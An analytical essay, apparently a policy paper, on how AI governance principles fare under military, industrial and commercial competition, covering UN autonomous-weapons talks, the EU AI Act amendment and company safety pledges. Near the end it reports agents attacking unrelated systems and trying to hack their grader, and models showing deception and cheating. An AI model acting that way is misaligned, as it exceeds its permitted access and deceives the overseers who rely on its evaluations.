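The report is more specific than the 2019 principles. But weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians were already unlawful, so the restrictions require little change from states and are shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. The human check on targets would have required more change from armies that now rely on AI to find targets.

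### Votes in the General Assembly

In New York a majority is enough. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has passed four resolutions on autonomous weapons:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the secretary-general | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
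| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completing the elements, with a view to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The number of supporting states has hardly changed, but the request they support is now stronger. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* put the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft at 42 in September 2025. A year later, the number had risen to 76.

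The United States moved the other way, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the next two. Competition is a poor explanation for this, because the resolutions are not binding. In 2025 the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that it passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States changed presidents between the 2024 and 2025 votes, while its rivals' weapons did not change to a comparable degree. Its dislike of a binding treaty goes back further, to at least 2021, when it proposed a code of conduct instead.

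In another 2025 vote, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Yet the United States, Britain and France had all publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, which looks forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

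### The review conference of November 2026

Delegates arrived in Geneva on 16 November with three proposals for next steps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to agree on a binding protocol within a year. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on such a protocol, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

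Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. It demanded that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates then did much of the week's work behind closed doors. At one point they had a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law, as Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reported, but it was dropped by the end of the last night.

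In 2026, states gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The group is to do this in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", but applied it to "possible measures", so the agreement to write an instrument is a modest advance.

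Accounts of who prevented a binding mandate differ. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately while the American delegates looked for a compromise. The same report lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Kommersant also names the first four as sceptics. It is less clear that France and Germany belong on this list, because NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. In September the French delegate had said that France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever could win consensus, which is consistent with both NPR's account and France settling for less in November.

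Russia's stated reason is that existing law already fully covers these weapons. Its delegate argued in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow also fears a ban aimed at "killer robots" would apply to automated systems it already has.

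The American paper makes a similar legal argument and adds two practical ones, according to Newsweek's account, which the Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* summarises. It argues that states could adopt voluntary rules sooner and update them as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. Israel holds that a weapon's legality depends on how soldiers use it and what part people play, not on its autonomy alone. Campaigners are trying to stigmatise the new technology, but India, which has stopped voting against the UN resolutions, asked delegates in September to avoid doing so and to remember that states face "different security realities".

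None of these governments argued publicly that it needed autonomous weapons because its enemies would have them. Competition may still have influenced them, since a legal objection is easier to defend in Geneva than a military one. The American point about ratification comes closest to a military argument, because a treaty that bound the United States but not Russia would create the dilemma the Dutch defence minister described. But the seven states were proposing a protocol that needed Russia's consent, so the point is stronger against a treaty negotiated in another forum.

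Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. Guterres had wanted such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). These readings are compatible because the UN compares the result with having no mandate at all, while the campaigners compare it with what most states had asked for.

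### What the consensus rule does

Because the CCW decides by consensus, a text can be only as strong as the most reluctant party allows. States also gain by delaying, because after three years of drafting, most delegations would rather accept a late deletion than go home without a report. In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" (Varella, 2026, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*). But on the last night of the November conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that states could not leave the table "with empty hands".

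Consensus also makes it hard to tell who opposes what. One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively resisting negotiations. Meyer replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. A government that privately dislikes a treaty can stay silent while another blocks it, so it is unclear how the rest would have acted if Russia had given way.

States last agreed to restrict a type of weapon under the CCW in the mid-1990s; a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions. Supporters of stronger rules on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated their own treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. Stop Killer Robots (2026) names the General Assembly as a possible forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

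That possibility gives even a blocking state some reason to compromise. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in any other forum would be "counterproductive", and vetoing everything might have led other states to walk out. But the threat to leave is weaker than it appears from the votes in New York. South Africa wants a treaty but still warned against moving the talks, because only the CCW brings the military powers together with everyone else. The landmine withdrawals support its caution. If Russia stayed out of a new treaty, any of its neighbours that joined would be accepting the same one-sided restraint that they have just abandoned on landmines.

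### The voluntary declarations

States that wanted quicker results, or feared binding rules, turned to declarations. The main series of declarations comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit.

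| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 47, rising to 58 a year later | yes | no |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | no | no |

Russia endorsed none of them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* lists the Political Declaration's ten measures, which include legal reviews, thorough testing, senior oversight of high-consequence systems and the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviour. The measures cover all military AI, including software that recommends targets to a human, which the CCW's definition leaves out. The declaration's first version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions,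 but the version they endorsed in November 2023 did not.

China signed the vague call to action in The Hague but not the more practical blueprint in Seoul. The 20 principles at A Coruña were more concrete still, covering chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. This time the United States did not sign either, though Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine did. This looks like the pattern Downs and colleagues would predict, in which support falls as commitments become more demanding.

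Besides competition with adversaries, strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything, delegates at A Coruña told Reuters. An adviser to the summit thought others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The strained relations may explain why some American allies held back, but they hardly explain China's position, since it had already declined to sign in Seoul. The American refusal came a month after Hegseth ordered his department to move faster, and three months after the vote against even informal talks on military AI. It could reflect a wish for military freedom, a general distrust of international texts, or both, and the available evidence is not enough to tell.

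Most states have moved towards binding rules since 2021, while the United States has moved away even from voluntary rules it helped to create. China has not signed a voluntary text since 2023, although the Guardian listed it in November among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. This may be what the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde meant by China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

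### American and Chinese doctrine

The Pentagon revised its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

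American delegates have defended this flexible wording in Geneva. They have consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. But in September they praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance, which suggests that they saw no conflict between those paragraphs and the directive.

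American doctrine still requires human judgment, and the wording of that requirement has changed less than the rules around it. The senior review exists only as departmental policy, so the waiver board that Hegseth created in January 2026 could set it aside. The doctrine has therefore moved away from the principles in practice.

China says autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. The ban it supports is narrow, though its language sounds stricter than the American position. In the 2021 count of states calling for new law, China wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop them. Its 2018 definition also excluded any weapon with an off switch. China has set out its views mainly in statements to the expert group, so outsiders cannot easily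 compare them with the orders that Chinese officers follow. Trump and Xi discussed human control in November 2026, but China's published doctrine shows no clear move toward a stricter or looser position.

### What armies are using

Many drones in Ukraine carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The operator normally chooses the target first, so a drone that can only steer itself towards that target would probably fall outside the September definition. A drone that could also pick its own target would fall within it, even if its operator never used the feature, because the definition depends on what the drone can do. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, although manufacturers expect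 people to keep deciding whether to strike.

Sources disagree on whether any army already lets machines choose human targets. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but the investigators did not establish that the drones had selected and killed anyone on their own. Stop Killer Robots, cited by Head Topics, says armies have tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Experts cited by the news agency DPA in November saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, and the rest is hard to resolve because armies seldom publish what the operator did.

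Drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the total does not separate those from remotely piloted ones, so it does not show how much autonomy contributed to the harm.

The largest change may be in software that the Geneva talks do not cover. Mother Jones reports that Israel used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in its war against Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, according to Antena 3, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If officers had to assess targets at that rate as software produced them, they would have little time for judgment. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand,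 however, so people may still have examined them.

Armies have moved away from the principles on the battlefield by leaving more of the work of finding and reaching targets to machines. In most of the cases that outsiders can examine, a person still seems to make the decision to strike, but the evidence does not show why. An army might keep a person in charge because it accepts the principle, or because the software still makes too many mistakes. In the second case, keeping a person in charge has not yet required the army to give up any advantage.

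## Civil AI rules when governments compete for industry

A government that regulates civil AI strictly may lose investment, engineers and tax revenue to countries with looser rules, though it does not risk losing a war. The European Union (EU) has tested this more than anyone else, because its AI Act of 2024 turned many common AI principles into law. An amendment in July 2026 postponed some of the act's main duties and added a new ban.

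### How strict rules drive companies away or spread abroad

Regulatory competition is strongest when a rule depends on where a company operates. Suppose a rule on training AI models costs a developer €10 million a year in one country and nothing in a neighbouring country. The developer can save that much by moving, so the first government has a reason to relax the rule. If the neighbour responds by weakening other rules, such as its environmental standards, the race to the bottom continues.

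A company can't avoid a rule by moving its offices abroad if the rule depends on where it sells. Suppose the developer earns €100 million a year from European customers before paying €10 million to comply with European rules. Leaving the market would cost it €90 million, so it complies. It may also follow the European rules everywhere if that costs an extra €4 million and a separate version for the rest of the world costs €6 million. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It lets a large market spread its rules abroad without any other government's consent.

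The AI Act's reach depends mostly on where AI systems are sold. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* (2026) is a compliance guide for companies in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The guide is evidence that foreign firms are preparing to obey the act when they do business in the EU, but not that they are adopting it worldwide. Companies can also easily sell different versions of their software in different markets. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and released it elsewhere.

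European politicians can still worry about competitiveness under such a rule. A start-up whose customers are all European has to comply for everything it sells, while an American rival can grow at home first and spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers. This is a reason to make compliance cheaper for young companies, but a company that moved to California would still have to comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe.

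### What the EU postponed

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if companies or officials use it in certain areas, such as hiring, lending and policing, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Among other things, developers of these systems must control the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argued that costs would rise and innovation would slow because technical standards were not ready and governments had been slow to appoint regulators. It estimated savings of €297–433 million in administrative costs, or less than one euro for each person in the EU. The figure excludes effects on investment and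 jobs. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In *AI Act*, Parliament's press release on the vote, the two members who led the work described the law very differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and wanted it to be simpler to build technology companies in Europe "and to stay in Europe". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the law extended some deadlines while preserving the act's structure.

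The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Its main changes were:

| Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 | Deferred |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 | Deferred |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from August 2026 | Required from December 2026 for systems already on sale | Deferred |
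| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Weakened |
| AI-generated intimate images without consent | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Added |

Deferring a duty changes only when it applies, while weakening it reduces what it requires once it does apply. A government abandons a principle only when it stops accepting the aim behind the duty. By this test, the EU has not abandoned its principles, since the preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), repeats the AI Act's aims and commits to the same level of protection. But governments seldom renounce a principle openly, which is consistent with the first view, so the amendment's details matter more than its preamble.

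The delay may permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without complying. The original act had a similar exemption, but the later date lets more systems qualify. Many will lose the exemption because companies update software often. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

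Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts, provided its failure would not endanger anyone. But they rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring developers to register systems in a public database if the developers had judged their own systems not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the registration duty in a shorter form.

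Much of the AI Act was not delayed. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. UNESCO's members had already ruled out the practice, but only voluntarily, and the Act made that principle enforceable law in Europe. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

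Critics attacked the postponement from opposite sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act regulates too much and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels only bought itself time. If so, the delay gives investors little reason to choose Europe, since the same costs will arrive later. Other critics object that people whom a biased program rejects for a job or a loan in 2027 will lack protections the EU had already promised. Both objections can be correct, in which case Europe has given up some protection without gaining much industry.

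### Why the EU added a ban at the same time

The Commission's list of proposals did not mention "nudification" apps, which alter photographs of real people to make them appear naked. Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to undress real people in images (The Journal, *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*). That March, members of the European Parliament added a ban to their amendments (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped design the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

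The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if it sells a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Developers may still build the underlying capability. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

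Enforcement of the ban began unevenly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank's research, reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. That same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It is too early to say whether the ban works, but websites run from outside Europe will be the hardest to stop.

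The official explanation that Europe was not ready partly justifies the delay. The developer of a hiring program must show that it is accurate and robust enough, which requires a standard that defines the threshold. A ban on AI that undresses people in images needs less technical detail. But the ban also took effect before all the regulators were in place, and the Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027. Lawmakers accepted these gaps for the ban but not for the hiring rules, so lack of preparation cannot be the whole reason for the delay.

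Cost and public sympathy probably explain the rest. The high-risk duties affect banks, employers and manufacturers, which every government wants to keep. Hardly any government wants to attract undressing apps, so no country would gain much by undercutting the ban, and large AI companies can often comply by improving their existing filters. The apps' victims are also easy to identify. A schoolgirl who finds a fake image of herself knows someone has wronged her, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program was biased. As Finnemore and Sikkink would expect, the more obvious harm was easier to campaign against.

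The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament says that industry lobbying endangered the ban during the negotiations. But the ban is still only modest evidence that a principle can survive competition, because it required Europe to give up so little business.

The December 2027 deadline will be a better test of whether competition for industry is delaying the rules. The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers set fixed dates and rejected the Commission's idea of tying them to the completion of standards. But the August 2026 date was also fixed, and lawmakers postponed it. If the standards are ready and lawmakers postpone the duties again, fear of losing industry will become the most likely explanation.

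### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the EU, governments have relied more on declarations, which they can sign without changing any law. Four summits since 2023 have each produced one:

| Summit | What governments promised | Who endorsed it | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To study the risks of the most capable AI together, including possible "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the main powers present |
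| Seoul, May 2024 | To work out when a model's risks become severe, and to pursue safety, innovation and inclusion together | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | To widen access to AI and make it inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To cooperate on seven themes, including access, growth, science and trusted systems | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, China and Britain | None among these three |

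The Seoul ministers came closest to a commitment that outsiders could check, because a threshold for severe risk would have shown companies when to stop. Sixteen companies made related promises at the same summit. Later texts covered more subjects and were less specific about danger. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

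The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration for different reasons. Vice President Vance made an argument about competitiveness, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text was not practical enough on global governance and said too little about national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it wanted weaker principles.

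Competition for investment was clear at the New Delhi summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX (2026). Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A host asking companies to build data centres has a reason to avoid a declaration that might alarm them.

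But the emphasis on growth also came from countries that fear being left out of AI more than they fear catastrophe. Fortune reported that many participants hoped smaller powers could prevent a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. They see access to AI as a question of fairness, one of the oldest AI principles. Safety remained one of the seven themes, so governments gave it a lower priority but did not abandon it.

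The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but this does not show that it had returned to the aims of Bletchley. The declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), and it stresses respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Downs and colleagues would expect more countries to sign a text that requires less of them. The number of signatories later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia.

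### A binding treaty with large exceptions

A treaty could reduce regulatory competition by holding many countries to the same minimum. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, according to Eunews (2024).

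The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but signatories don't have to apply it until they ratify it and it takes effect. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five and not the three. At the end of June, the convention was still not in force for the EU, and Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. China has not signed.

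The convention also leaves out the areas where competition is fiercest. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. For private companies, a party can choose between applying the convention's own obligations and taking other suitable measures. These exceptions made it easier for governments with different laws to sign, but a country could ratify the convention and still offer companies much lighter rules than its neighbours do.

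### UNESCO and China's new organisation

The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. South Asian Herald reports that, besides its complaint about social and cultural causes, the State Department objected to the admission of Palestine and to UNESCO's attention to the UN's development goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". Neither objection has much to do with AI. UNESCO's recommendation on AI is voluntary, so leaving ends no legal duty, and the recommendation will still apply to the other members. But the United States will lose its say in how UNESCO develops and monitors it. Experts told Axios that the departure would let China gain influence in the UN system.

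China is also building its own institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for common rules that would balance innovation with safety, and said AI should remain "under human control", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organization is outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Eight more countries soon joined, and most members are from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

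The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Few governments would object to either. Governments are competing over who will write the detailed standards and supply the technology. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises a commentary that contrasts American export controls with China's offer of open-source AI and help with development. A country with no AI industry has little to lose by joining and may gain access to models and training.

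China could in this way export its standards by supplying technology, much as the EU exports its rules by controlling access to a large market. It is too soon to know whether China will, because the organisation had not settled its leadership by August 2026. Countries can join without choosing a side. Brazil, for example, is a founding member and has adhered to the OECD's AI principles since 2019.

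## Company safety pledges under commercial pressure

Since 2023, many of the leading AI developers have published safety policies that describe which dangers they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. A company that keeps these promises may lose sales to one that never made them. Several companies have since rewritten their policies in public, so outsiders can see what they gave up and what reasons they offered.

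### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals had gone ahead.

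Twenty companies had signed the commitments by March 2025, and most had done the easiest part, which was to publish a policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted twelve that had done so. In a statement at the end of the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' plans.

It is harder to tell whether companies do what their policies require. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was a little over half overall, but 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected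 its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero.

Vague wording also lets companies dispute whether they have broken a pledge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available that March and published safety details only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the first version "experimental", and the two sides disagreed about whether making that version available counted as a release.

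### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would have to stop even if nobody else did.

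The promise had an exception from the start, and Anthropic widened it with later revisions. OpenAI and Google wrote similar conditions into their own policies:

| Policy | When the company might relax its safeguards or continue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic has consulted governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk to the world |
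| Google, February 2025 | Other developers have not adopted similar protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor has already released a comparable or better model |

OpenAI's clause, in its Preparedness Framework, is the most carefully limited. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on an invented 100-point scale, and a reckless rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 30. OpenAI could then drop to 31. The least careful company therefore still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. The test of overall risk is also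 weaker than it looks, because each of several companies could truthfully say that its own change added little.

Anthropic's February 2026 condition is much easier to meet. Anthropic said it would not stop developing a model classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Leading developers are often only months apart, so a company in second place could nearly always meet this condition.

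Anthropic cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0 of its policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to tying itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed the slow pace of federal regulation.

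This is unusually direct evidence for the first view, because companies seldom admit that a rival's conduct made them weaken a principle. But the company has an interest in blaming its rivals, since that sounds better than admitting it wanted the revenue, and either motive would have produced the same revision.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks that the company should never have made such specific commitments and that aspirational goals work better. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and so made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He does credit Anthropic with announcing the change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy. His objection is serious in an assurance game, because a company that has dropped one promise gives its rivals less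 reason to believe its later ones.

Anthropic's old policy had some effect before the company rewrote it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards required by its third safety level, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks. Legislators then built on the idea in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows them to change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, but a company can still openly rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February.

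Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with public reports on risk, outside review of those reports, and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic has met at least one of those goals early. In February it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to match the effectiveness of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that an automated system reached this standard in October. Anthropic judged its own success. The goal did not require it to delay a product or slow its research, so rivals gained nothing from its compliance.

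### The call to slow down together

In January 2026 Amodei dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI, but on 12 September he called for it, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a large group of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the software company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

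Amodei proposed pacing, which means slowing gains in capability enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its staff, systems and training methods, much as an employee would have.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
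3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models showed enough deception and cheating to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. But evaluators do not slow development themselves, and the steps that would slow it depended on other companies and governments. Amodei was therefore not reviving the promise to pause alone that Anthropic had dropped in February.

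Other company leaders responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards but did not think companies had to wait for them. Musk, whose AI company had become SpaceXAI, also said development needed to slow. Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind also backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Earlier in the year Hassabis, like Amodei, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with the call.

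Each supporter gave up little by endorsing a joint slowdown, because no company had to slow down until the others did. Their statements are consistent with an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. They are also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company might call for a joint slowdown while hoping that only its rivals would slow down.

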